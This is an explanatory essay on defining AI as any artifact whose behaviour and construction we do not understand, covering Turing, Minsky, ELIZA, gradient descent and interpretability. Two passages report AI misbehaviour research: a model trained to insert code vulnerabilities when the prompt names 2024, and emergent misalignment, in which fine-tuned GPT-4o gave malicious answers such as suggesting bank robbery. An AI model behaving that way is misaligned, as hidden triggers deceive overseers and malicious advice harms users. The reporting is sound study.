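# Defining AI as any artifact whose behaviour and construction we do not understand

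## What does the definition claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a branch of computer science and the everyday name for the systems it produces, such as chess programs, image recognisers and chatbots. John McCarthy and colleagues coined the phrase in a 1955 proposal for a research meeting at Dartmouth College, and people have disagreed about its meaning since. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang reports that the field has no widely accepted definition and cites a survey that found hundreds of definitions of intelligence alone. Most well-known definitions describe an ability. For example, Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote that intelligence usually means "the ability to solve hard problems".

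Another proposal defines an artificial intelligence as any artifact whose behaviour and construction we do not understand, without mentioning any ability. We can call this the opacity definition, since a system is opaque to a person who does not know its relevant workings. Alan Turing came close to the idea in 1950, and researchers today often describe AI systems in similar words. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to explain neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that these networks may be among the most consequential artefacts humanity has built and that we do not understand how they work.

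However, Barez and colleagues are describing AI systems there, and a description is weaker than a definition. We could fail to understand AI systems and also fail to understand plenty of other things we make. The opacity definition adds the converse, that any artifact we do not understand is an AI.

### Conditions and counterexamples

Philosophers usually state a definition of this kind as a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. A necessary condition is a feature that everything in a class must have; a sufficient condition is a feature that by itself puts a thing in the class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the traditional definition of a Cockney as an example. Birth within the sound of the Bow Bells is necessary, because nobody born elsewhere is a Cockney, and also sufficient, because nothing more is required. The opacity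 definition has the same form:

Something is an AI if and only if it is an artifact and we understand neither its behaviour nor its construction.

The definition claims that each of its three clauses is necessary and that together they are sufficient, so one counterexample to either claim refutes it. Defining a bird as an animal that flies, for example, fails on both counts, because bats fly but are not birds, and penguins are birds that do not fly. Similarly, an artifact that baffles us but is plainly not an AI would show that the three clauses are not sufficient, and an AI that we understand well would show that they are not all necessary. A defender can fix the first problem by adding a clause and the second by dropping or loosening one, but each fix can make the other problem worse.

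Even if all and only opaque artifacts were AI systems, opacity might not be what makes them AI. The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes a reason why something is so from a reason for thinking that it is so. If I opened a locked door without force, that is a reason for thinking that I used the key, but it is not why I used it. Similarly, perhaps a system is an AI because it learns, for example, and systems that learn also tend to be hard to understand. Opacity would then be good evidence that a system is an AI, but it wouldn't explain what makes it one.

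How much a counterexample matters depends on what the definition is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes descriptive definitions, which are meant to fit the way people already use a word, from stipulative ones, which assign a meaning without any commitment to matching that use. A mismatch with existing usage counts only against a descriptive definition. If an author stipulates that "AI" will mean "opaque artifact" in a paper, finding an opaque artifact that people wouldn't ordinarily call an AI does not refute the definition.

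A descriptive definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones either. So even if every AI now running were opaque, a coherent story about a transparent AI would count against the opacity definition's intensional adequacy.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term explication for a kind of definition between report and stipulation. An explication respects the central uses of a word, stipulates the rest, and is offered as a "good thing to mean" for some purpose. Wang similarly distinguishes a working definition from a dictionary definition, and borrows Carnap's four requirements for the former: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. The opacity definition is simple, but Wang wants a working definition to set a goal for research, and it is hard to see how an engineer could adopt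 this one as a design goal. It might be more useful to somebody who wants to know which machines call for caution. Its exactness depends on its individual words, which are less precise than they look.

### Artifact, "we" and "understand"

The word "artifact" excludes natural things, so a hurricane or a human brain is not AI under the opacity definition, however little anyone understands it. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, an artifact is something that a maker intentionally produces for a purpose by modifying materials. This rules out stars, as well as wood shavings, which a carver produces unintentionally. Software can qualify, because an artifact in the philosophical sense need not be tangible.

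The entry also reports the philosopher Steven Vogel's argument that building anything involves "black boxes all the way down", because every maker relies on processes they neither designed nor understand. A potter can throw a good bowl without knowing any of the chemistry of clay. If Vogel is right, no maker fully understands what they make, and the definition needs a threshold for how much ignorance makes an artifact an AI. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, adopt an account of opacity as "the degree of unknown elements in a machine". If that account is right, either somebody must pick a cut-off or being an AI is a matter of degree.

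It is also hard to say who "we" are. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. Its example is a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", although the bank could find out the reasons. The program is opaque to the customer but not to the bank. It is also unclear whether "we" means a single person or everyone's combined knowledge. The textbook chapter *What is Artificial Intelligence?* observes that modern computers, from hardware to software, are more complicated than any human can understand. Yet manufacturers build them reliably, because thousands of specialists each understand a part.

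### Networks, weights and training

The definition is of interest today mostly because of neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the total, such as "keep the total if it is positive, otherwise output zero". The neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, so that a network can take in the numbers encoding a photograph and output the name of an animal. Designers choose the layout, but a training program sets the weights, which determine the function the network computes. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes a common case, in which the program starts from some initial weights, then repeatedly runs labelled examples through the network,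 measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The developers then test the result on examples that they held back.

A network with a single weight *w*, which multiplies its input, can show how training finds a rule. Its one training example has input 2 and correct output 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (6 − 2)² = 16. Raising *w* to 2 cuts the error to 4, and raising it to 3 cuts it to 0. The network now multiplies by three although nobody wrote that rule down, and anyone can read the rule from the weight. In large models, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), training adjusts billions of weights and produces a dense web of connections that nobody can easily decipher. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

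### Three senses of "construction"

Whether we understand the construction of a trained network depends on what "construction" means. If it means how the network is made, we know a great deal. Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that students in a first machine-learning class often have to write the central training algorithm themselves. Developers also have a complete list of the network's parts, if that is what "construction" means, since they can print every weight.

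They generally cannot give the mechanism, which is how the parts produce the result. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adopts Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its component parts, their operations and their organisation. A printout of weights leaves out the operations and the organisation. Duede and Davey grant that a trained network is transparent in a "numerically trivial sense", but hold that it is opaque in the sense that matters, because we do not know what algorithm it carries out.

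Length alone does not make a computation opaque in the definition's sense. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof relied on a computer that checked 1,834 cases over more than a month, and no human can go through it line by line. Even so, Appel and Haken knew exactly what the program was doing at each stage, because it did what they would have done by hand. If a neural network did the same job in a minute, an observer might be able to tell which case it was working on and still have no idea how it was evaluating that case.

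Even the process of making an AI is less transparent than the classroom exercise suggests. Stein and Raidl call our failure to understand how the weights evolve during training "learning opacity", and they stress that even designers with full access to the process lack this understanding. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) draws a related distinction between describing a trained network's mechanisms and explaining how and why they formed.

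The technical vocabulary does little to separate these senses. Duede and Davey report that the philosopher Kathleen Creel calls a system algorithmically transparent if we know and can make sense of the procedures that govern its behaviour. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) applies the same term to the training algorithm, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to the mathematical steps from input to output. A reader told that a network "lacks algorithmic transparency" therefore has to check which of these the writer means.

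### Three senses of understanding behaviour

A person who understands what an artifact does may be able to predict its output, explain an output afterwards, or state the general rule that its outputs follow. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. A car owner may know that the engine will not start on damp mornings without knowing why. Crash investigators can explain a failure that nobody predicted. Stein and Raidl use the example of a ball on the ridge of a roof. The physics is elementary, but a tiny difference in the starting position determines which side the ball rolls down, so in practice nobody can predict it.

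Researchers call the strictest version of the prediction test simulatability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* counts a model as simulatable if a human can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. A short decision tree meets this standard, but a network with billions of weights does not, even though every step is ordinary arithmetic.

A tester can also predict a model's outputs correctly while relying on a mistaken rule, because testers see outputs for a finite set of inputs and the model will accept indefinitely many others. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who tried only 2023 would have correctly predicted secure code every time but been wrong about how the model behaves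 overall.

### Neither, or not both

The word "and" makes the definition ambiguous. "Whose behaviour and construction we do not understand" can mean that we understand neither, or that there is at least one we do not understand. If B stands for "we understand the behaviour" and C for "we understand the construction", the strict reading is ¬B ∧ ¬C and the loose one is ¬(B ∧ C), which is equivalent to ¬B ∨ ¬C. The table sorts four familiar objects from the standpoint of an adult with no technical training, where understanding the behaviour means being able to predict outputs and understanding the construction means knowing the mechanism.

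| | We understand the construction | We do not understand the construction |
|---|---|---|
| **We understand the behaviour** | Scissors | Refrigerator |
| **We do not understand the behaviour** | A pair of dice | Chatbot |

On the strict reading, only the chatbot is an AI. On the loose reading, the refrigerator and the dice are AIs too, which is reason enough to reject that reading. How we classify the dice also depends on what "understand" means. Nobody can predict a throw, but everybody knows that each face comes up about one time in six. If knowing this counts as understanding their behaviour, the dice belong in the same category as the scissors.

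The definition can be read in eighteen ways, even before specifying who "we" are, because "construction" has three senses, understanding behaviour has three and "and" has two. Most of these readings are unworkable. If "construction" meant the training recipe or the list of weights, developers would understand the construction of nearly every network they make. If "and" also meant that an AI must be something we understand in neither respect, almost none of those networks would be AI to them. If understanding behaviour meant only predicting it, an image recogniser would stop being AI once its developers had tested it enough to predict its answers. The most promising reading takes "construction" as mechanism, "behaviour" as general rule and "and" in the strict sense just described. On this reading, an AI is an artifact for which we can state neither the rule that its outputs follow nor the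 mechanism that produces them.

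## Who first tied machine intelligence to not understanding the machine?

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the connection in February 1947, in a lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he had designed for the National Physical Laboratory. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, calls it the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Turing returned to the connection several times before his death in 1954, and Marvin Minsky and Joseph Weizenbaum later proposed their own versions.

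The people who linked intelligence with a lack of understanding did not all make the same claim. Such a claim may be about what the word "intelligence" means, how people react to machines, or what the machines are like. The difference matters because people's reactions can be mistaken. For example, they may wrongly stop calling a machine intelligent once they understand it.

### Turing's lecture and the chess experiment

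Turing told his audience in 1947 that people had so far given computing machines only jobs that they had thought out in detail, so that the user fully understood "what in principle is going on all the time". He asked them to imagine a machine that could modify its own instructions. After a while the instructions might change beyond recognition, yet the machine might still produce the results its makers wanted, by a much more efficient method. Its makers would not have foreseen this progress. Turing compared the machine to a pupil who learns a lot from a master and adds much more by his own work, and said that in such a case "one is obliged to regard the machine as showing intelligence".

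Here Turing was talking about machines, and he credited them with intelligence for making progress that nobody foresaw. A machine that scrambled its instructions until it printed gibberish might be just as unpredictable, but it would have made no progress, and nothing in the lecture suggests that Turing would have called it intelligent.

His 1948 report for the laboratory, "Intelligent Machinery", ends with a section called "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself. He thought we are little tempted to see intelligence in something if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little underlying plan. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent, because one of them has found out the rules it follows.

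Turing attached a small experiment to this remark. It uses a "paper machine", a person carrying out a program with pencil and paper. He said it was not difficult to devise one that plays passable chess. The three participants are A and C, who are rather poor chess players, and B, who works the paper machine. B should be both a mathematician and a chess player, so as to work it reasonably fast. C plays against an opponent in another room, either A or the paper machine, and tries to tell which it is. Turing thought C might find this quite difficult, and said he had done the experiment in a less idealised form.

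B can find a rule behind every move that the paper machine makes, but C can't, so the same moves might seem like clerical work to B and like the work of a thinking opponent to C. However, the experiment tests only half of Turing's remark. It could show that a person who does not know the rules mistakes the machine for a human player, but somebody would have to teach C the rules and repeat the experiment to show that ignorance of them makes the difference. Turing also did not report the number of games or wrong guesses.

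In this remark, Turing described when we are tempted "to imagine intelligence" but left open whether we are right to do so. Philosophers call a concept response-dependent if it applies to a thing because of how observers respond to it, and some of what Turing wrote fits that description. But the same report also gives a more ordinary account of intelligence, in which an intelligent mind needs discipline, which a computer already has, and something more, which Turing called initiative. He set researchers the task of discovering "the nature of this residue" in humans and copying it in machines. If intelligence were simply whatever we fail to understand, initiative would stop being part of intelligence once researchers discovered its nature, and copying it would not make a machine intelligent.

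Turing's remark also doesn't support the idea that opacity is sufficient for intelligence. We are not tempted to see intelligence in a machine that seems to have no plan, however little we understand it. Even the claim that opacity is necessary depends on a conjunction, as the opacity definition does. Turing wrote "explain and predict", so a person who can predict a machine but not explain it may still see intelligence there. Copeland quotes the line in a later chapter as "explain or predict", which would make either ability enough to remove the temptation.

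### Machines that their makers cannot describe

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed the imitation game instead of defining "think". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. Turing wanted to allow machines built with every engineering technique, but to exclude "men born in the usual manner". He also wanted to allow for a machine that works although its makers cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates, because they built it by largely experimental methods.

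Turing found it hard to satisfy all of these wishes at once. Biologists might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, which he thought would deserve the highest praise but would not count as constructing a thinking machine. He therefore dropped the wish to permit every technique and restricted the game to digital computers.

In this passage Turing allows machines into the game whether or not their makers can explain them. The opacity definition goes further and requires that we not understand the machine.

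Later in the paper Turing explained how people might come to build a computer they did not fully understand. He estimated that, at his own working speed, about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write a program that played the game well. He suggested instead writing a simpler program that simulated a child's mind, and then teaching it. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment.

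That machine may not satisfy the strict reading of the opacity definition, which requires that we understand neither its construction nor its behaviour. Turing's teacher does not know the mechanism but can partly predict the outputs. If such prediction counts as understanding the behaviour, the machine is opaque only in its construction. It clearly meets both conditions only if understanding the behaviour requires knowing a general rule for it.

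Turing was also predicting the teacher's ignorance more than reporting it. He had taught one simple machine on paper, using signals he called pain and pleasure, and by the time he finished he knew how it worked. In his 1948 account, he first watched its visible actions for some thousands of steps and reconstructed the table that governed them. He found the method a little disappointing because it was so unlike the way anyone teaches a child.

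The 1950 paper also contains Turing's clearest denial that opacity is enough to make a machine intelligent. He wrote that most of the programs we could put into a computer would make it do something we could not make sense of, or that looked completely random. In his view, intelligent behaviour presumably departs only slightly from the disciplined behaviour of ordinary computation, without becoming random or falling into pointless loops. On this account, few of the programs that baffle us would be intelligent.

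Turing had himself written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. He used the program to argue that our failure to find the laws behind a thing's behaviour does not prove that there are none. He did not suggest that the program was intelligent.

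Elsewhere in the paper, Turing compared the mind to an onion. We find a mental operation that we can explain in purely mechanical terms, say that it isn't the real mind, strip it off like a skin, and then do the same with what remains. Turing asked whether we would ever reach the real mind, or only a last skin with nothing in it. Someone who keeps peeling is using "the real mind" to mean whatever nobody has explained yet. Turing did not think the comparison proved anything, and classed it among "recitations tending to produce belief".

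### "Unimaginative donkey-work"

In a 1951 BBC radio talk, Turing answered an objection that Ada Lovelace had raised in the 1840s. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned by Charles Babbage, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Her objection already ties what a machine can be credited with to what its users know. Turing agreed that a machine does what we order, but denied that we must know what our orders will lead to. He compared this to planting a seed, which grows whether or not we understand germination. If a program led a machine to do "something interesting which we had not anticipated", he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

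In January 1952 the BBC recorded a discussion called "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?" The philosopher Richard Braithwaite led it, and the other speakers were Turing, the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who was sceptical of machine intelligence. Jefferson asked Turing for a mechanical definition of thinking. Turing said he did not want to give one, and that if he had to, he could only call it "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He did not see why they needed to agree on a definition.

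Turing came closest to the opacity definition later in the programme, while explaining how a machine might recognise an analogy. Someone who can't follow a double negative may understand it when told that crossing the road twice puts you back where you started. Turing guessed that the brain uses the same part for both ideas because they have the same logical pattern. If so, he said, a digital computer could do the same.

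Braithwaite asked how. Turing replied that he had left a great deal to the imagination, but that a longer explanation would probably make his listeners uneasy. They would grant that a machine could do all that, but say they wouldn't call it thinking. As soon as people can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, he said, they regard the process as "unimaginative donkey-work". Someone with this view might be tempted to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand". If this is right, he said, to make a thinking machine is to make one that "does interesting things without our really understanding quite how it is done".

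Jefferson took this to be about the brain, and agreed that we don't know the wiring in men. Turing replied that this was not at all what he meant. Engineers know the wiring of their computer, he said, but it still sometimes does something weird they had not expected. They could in principle have predicted it, but that is usually too much trouble. He added that anyone who worked out all of a computer's results in advance would hardly need the computer.

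Turing's engineers therefore know how they made the machine and what its parts are. They have not worked out how those parts lead to this particular result, but only because of the effort involved. Under the definition Turing said one might be tempted by, the machine would stop being a thinking machine as soon as somebody traced what it had done.

It would be a stretch to say that Turing proposed this definition. He hedged it twice, with "might be tempted" and "if this is right", and attributed the view to an imaginary listener who refuses to call any explained process thinking. He then asked what "thinking" would mean if that reaction were correct. He also required a thinking machine to do interesting things, which the opacity definition does not require of an AI. A program that prints gibberish for reasons nobody can find would satisfy the opacity definition but not Turing's condition.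 His exact wording is slightly uncertain, because Copeland took the text from a BBC script that nobody had checked against the broadcast.

Newman doubted that the reaction was correct. He said people are disappointed to learn that computers only add and multiply and use the results to decide what to add and multiply next, but that to conclude "that's not thinking" begs the question. He compared this to looking through binoculars at the mosaics in the old churches of Ravenna. A visitor who does so sees little coloured stones with cement in between, and might say that the mosaics aren't really pictures. Newman's own standard for when a machine has begun to think was that it could solve mathematical problems for which no method is known, in the way that people do. A machine could meet that standard whether or not anyone understood it.

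### Minsky in 1961

Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the techniques that programs of the time used to search for solutions, recognise patterns and make plans. Towards the end he observed that he had found nothing he could isolate as intelligence. He was confident that programmers would sooner or later build great problem-solvers by combining such techniques, and that no single technique would be the seat of intelligence. He saw the question of what intelligence "really is" as more a matter of aesthetics or dignity than a technical one. The word seemed to him to mean little more than the performances "which we happen to respect, but do not understand".

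Marvin Minsky compared intelligence to what mathematicians call depth. Once they really understand the proof of a theorem, its content seems trivial. He thought programmers have a similar experience, because no central part of a program accounts for its intelligence. The high-level routines only select which subroutine runs next, and the subroutines that do the work consist of loops and trivial operations.

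Minsky was explaining the word "intelligence", so he came closer to offering a definition than Turing did. But his account includes our respect for a performance, which the opacity definition leaves out. He also did not restrict the word to machines, since we respect and fail to understand many human performances too. Above all, he warned against concluding that programmed computers cannot think. He wrote that our sense of mystery about the human mind may also weaken once we understand its structure and program, and referred readers to two of his earlier papers, a 1956 report and a paper for a 1958 symposium at Teddington, near London. On this view, understanding a machine removes our sense of mystery about it without changing the problems it can solve.

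Minsky discussed opaque machines in a footnote. Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play checkers, argued that machines do not think because reliable computers do only what people instruct them to do. Minsky replied that the programmer does not necessarily know everything that will result from those instructions. He said a programmer might set up an evolutionary system "whose limitations are for him unclear and possibly incomprehensible". Like Turing in 1950, Minsky allowed for such machines but did not make opacity a condition of intelligence.

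In another footnote, Minsky predicted that neural networks with little built-in structure would never rival deliberately designed programs at solving problems. The success of trained networks has since proved him wrong, but the prediction helps show what he meant in 1961. He expected people to design the best problem-solving machines piece by piece, so he can hardly have thought that a machine was intelligent only if its designers didn't understand it.

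### ELIZA and STUDENT

Weizenbaum (1966), a computer scientist at MIT, described the same loss of mystery with ELIZA, a program he had written to carry on typed conversations. Many people consider it the first chatbot, but *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) points out that he meant it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines. ELIZA looks for keywords in what the user types and applies rules attached to them in a script. For example, a rule can turn any sentence of the form "I am X" into the question "How long have you been X?" If ELIZA finds no keyword, it gives a stock remark.

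Weizenbaum began his paper, *ELIZA*, with the maxim that to explain is to explain away. Programs can dazzle even experienced observers, he wrote, but once someone explains a program's workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". What remains is a collection of procedures, each quite comprehensible, and the observer thinks, "I could have written that". Weizenbaum said he wanted readers to re-evaluate ELIZA in this way, and that few programs had ever needed it more.

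This is a claim about observers, and an early description of what people now call the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a technique AI once it works and is understood. But Weizenbaum thought the observers were right to change their minds about ELIZA, which conflicts with the opacity definition. A user who knows nothing of the script cannot state the rule that ELIZA's replies follow or say what produces them. If "we" means that user, the opacity definition makes ELIZA an AI, and the impressed user is correct. Weizenbaum published his explanation because he thought such users were mistaken.

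In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) drew a different lesson from a similar program, STUDENT, which Daniel Bobrow wrote in the 1960s to solve algebra problems stated in English. STUDENT relied on the guess that "is" usually means "equals". It did not work out what "Bill's father's uncle" means, and only detected that the phrase resembles "Bill's father". With a couple of hundred such facts, it sometimes got the right answer.

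A reader who learns this may decide that STUDENT only used tricks to get around the real meanings of the words. Minsky asked whether what we call meanings might themselves be "clever bags of tricks". If they are, explaining how a program works cannot by itself show that the program understands nothing, since an explanation of a human mind would look much the same. He also objected to the idea that creativity can never be explained just because nobody can explain it now, and predicted that AI research would change our view of thinking from "opaque mysteries" to something complex but comprehensible.

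Minsky's best-known statement on the subject comes from *Intelligence*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). He wrote that our minds contain processes that let us solve problems we consider difficult, and that "intelligence" is "our name for whichever of those processes we don't yet understand". He put "definition" in quotation marks when he referred to this sentence, and granted that some people dislike it because its meaning is bound to keep changing. He thought it better to explain how we use an old, vague word like "intelligence" than to say what it means. Copeland reports that Minsky compared intelligence to the "unexplored regions of Africa", which disappear as soon as we discover them.

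Copeland also writes that Turing had put forward the same view in 1952. Both men thought that we apply the word to fewer things as we understand more, but Turing drew a conclusion about machines, whereas Minsky's sentence is about processes in our own minds. Suppose that engineers built a machine that solved hard problems by a method unlike anything in the human brain, and that nobody could explain how it worked. It would be a thinking machine by the definition that Turing said one might be tempted by, and an AI by the opacity definition, but Minsky's sentence leaves open what to call it.

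## Why does the definition appeal to people who build and study trained systems?

Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what went on inside it. Developers of large neural networks are now in that position, even though they wrote the training program and can print every weight. Some of them might therefore come to think that what sets these networks apart from other software is that nobody understands them.

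### One step of training

A training program usually changes each weight by some version of a rule that programmers call gradient descent:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the error rises as the weight rises. Take again the network with a single weight *w*, which multiplies its input, and the single training example with input 2 and correct output 6. When *w* is 1, the squared error is 16. Raising *w* to 1.01 brings the error down to about 15.84. A rise of 0.01 therefore cuts the error by about 0.16, which makes the gradient −16. The programmer chooses the step size. If it is 0.05, the rule gives

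new weight = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

and the error drops to 5.76. At 1.8 the gradient is −9.6, so the second step takes the weight to 2.28. After ten steps it is about 2.99, and the network very nearly multiplies by three. A step size of 0.3 would have overshot to 5.8 on the first step and raised the error to about 31.

The example so far is easy to follow, but a second weight makes it harder. Suppose the network multiplies its input by *u* and then by *v*. Any two numbers whose product is 3 will work. If both weights start at 1, training in small steps brings each of them to about 1.73. If they start at 2 and 1, they end near 2.20 and 1.36. Both networks multiply their input by 3, but nobody chose either pair of weights, and neither weight alone multiplies by 3. The gradient for *u* also depends on the current value of *v*, so we can't explain a change to one weight without knowing the other.

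The training rule still works in a network with billions of weights, because each step tends to lower the error a little, and after many steps the network gets most answers right. But the rule depends only on the error, so it keeps any arrangement of weights that helps, whether or not a person could make sense of it. A developer can say that a particular weight is 0.37 because a long series of small adjustments left it there, but that doesn't explain what the weight does.

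The training code can be very short. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) describes a Python script of about 200 lines in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote the complete algorithm for training and running a GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) gives a similar example from image recognition, where fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording understand the code, but they cannot say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

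Lillicrap and Kording trace the difference to the source of the network's knowledge, most of which comes from the world rather than the programmer. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and no short formula yields such facts. Some tasks do have short solutions, such as tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough for unbeatable play even though there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows a similarly compact set of rules for Go. The complexity comes partly from the tasks themselves, since a hand-written program for recognising objects would also need an enormous number of facts, though a programmer would have put each of them there on purpose.

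### A payroll program

Suppose a payroll program pays time and a half for every hour beyond forty. A programmer wrote that rule because the employment contract requires it, and can point to the clause. If a payslip is wrong, someone can trace the amount back to an error in the code or the timesheet. When the contract changes, the programmer edits the rule and can predict which payslips will change.

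In *Developing a Grounded View of AI*, Mao and Hong (2025) say that engineers design conventional programs according to selected rules, which let people predict the programs' behaviour. The rules behind an AI program's behaviour are "hidden or only weakly observable". This difference also affects testing. An accountant can check a payroll program by working out each employee's correct pay, but there is no single expected answer to compare with a chatbot's reply about how to fix a broken lamp. The argument about testing fits chatbots better than image recognisers, whose developers have a correct label for every test photograph but still can't say how the network arrives at it.

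Mao and Hong think people confuse rule-following with repeatability when they say that ordinary software always does the same thing while AI is random. A conventional program can handle chance if its designers understand the probabilities involved. A language model that always picked its top-ranked next word would give the same reply to the same prompt every time, but it would be no easier to understand.

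Even so, Mao and Hong first characterise an AI program by its abilities, which include conversing in natural language, reasoning autonomously and adapting. They then report that the law governing its behaviour remains largely concealed, but they do not use this to define AI.

### Grown, not crafted

The best-known statement by a developer is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He writes that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own creations work, and that they are right to be, because this ignorance is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". A video game character speaks a line because a person programmed it in, but when a generative AI system summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose those words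 or why it sometimes makes a mistake.

Amodei credits his co-founder Chris Olah with saying that trained systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener chooses the species, the water, the sunlight and the trellis, but not the exact shape of the plant. Similarly, developers choose the network's layout, the kind of data and the training algorithm, but not the mechanism that develops from them.

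Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the world to stop trying to build superhuman AI, titled the second chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted". In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they argue that the AI consists of numbers, and that the readable code is the automated machinery that adjusts them. They think this explains why some engineers are indignant when they hear that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI. These engineers take it to mean that nobody understands the growing process, which they understand very well, so the two sides mean different things by "construction".

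Some people have disputed the claim that we don't understand these systems. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares recount that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque models. Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team that tries to explain neural networks, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm later conceded, when pressed, that it was not true. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott reports a milder objection from a reviewer, who criticised one of his manuscripts on the ground that we already know, more or less, how language models work.

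In reply, Trott distinguishes not knowing why a network trained only to predict the next word picks up other abilities from not knowing how its weights produce those abilities. He imagines a machine of cogs and levers whose builders train it to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes. To their surprise, it also learns to drive. They know exactly what they trained it to do and can inspect every cog, but they can't say why it learned to drive or which cogs steer it. He has mixed feelings about the gardening metaphor because it conveys that people can make something without fully understanding it but doesn't specify what they don't understand.

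Amodei's word "unprecedented" is probably too strong. Doctors have long used anaesthetics, and Trott lists anaesthesia among the things we understand less well than a toaster oven. Amodei himself adds in a footnote that we understand many natural and artificial systems, such as snowflakes and economies, in principle but not in detail. His contrast with ordinary software is better supported. Two people who think companies like Anthropic are endangering everyone agree with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on that contrast, although they disagree with him about what to do. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), by September 2026 every leading AI company had a team trying to understand what its own systems were doing.

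Researchers have begun to recover parts of the mechanism, but progress is uneven even in small networks. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a leading language model called Astra read about 17,000 weights of a network that represented a simple video game. It reliably reconstructed the game's layout but missed some of its mechanics, such as which action hits a mole.

None of these people concludes that opacity makes a system an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that idea outright in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, where they call the chess program Deep Blue a "fully understood" AI. IBM's engineers wrote Deep Blue by hand, and it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI systems as "grown, not crafted", but they don't use that description to decide what counts as an AI.

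### Emergent misalignment

Most of this evidence concerns construction. The definition also requires that we not understand an AI's behaviour. People who think we don't understand it often cite a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe the experiment and repeat it at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

Betley's team took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples). The examples were 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The team then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and it gave malicious answers to a wide range of them. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

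Two control experiments made the result stranger. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, reports that fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user's request gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as teaching. The answers in the two insecure datasets were identical, so the stated purpose must have made the difference.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, and all eight produced broad misalignment. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They think the effect surprises people because we would describe the training with one concept ("producing insecure code") and the result with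 a very different one ("being generally evil").

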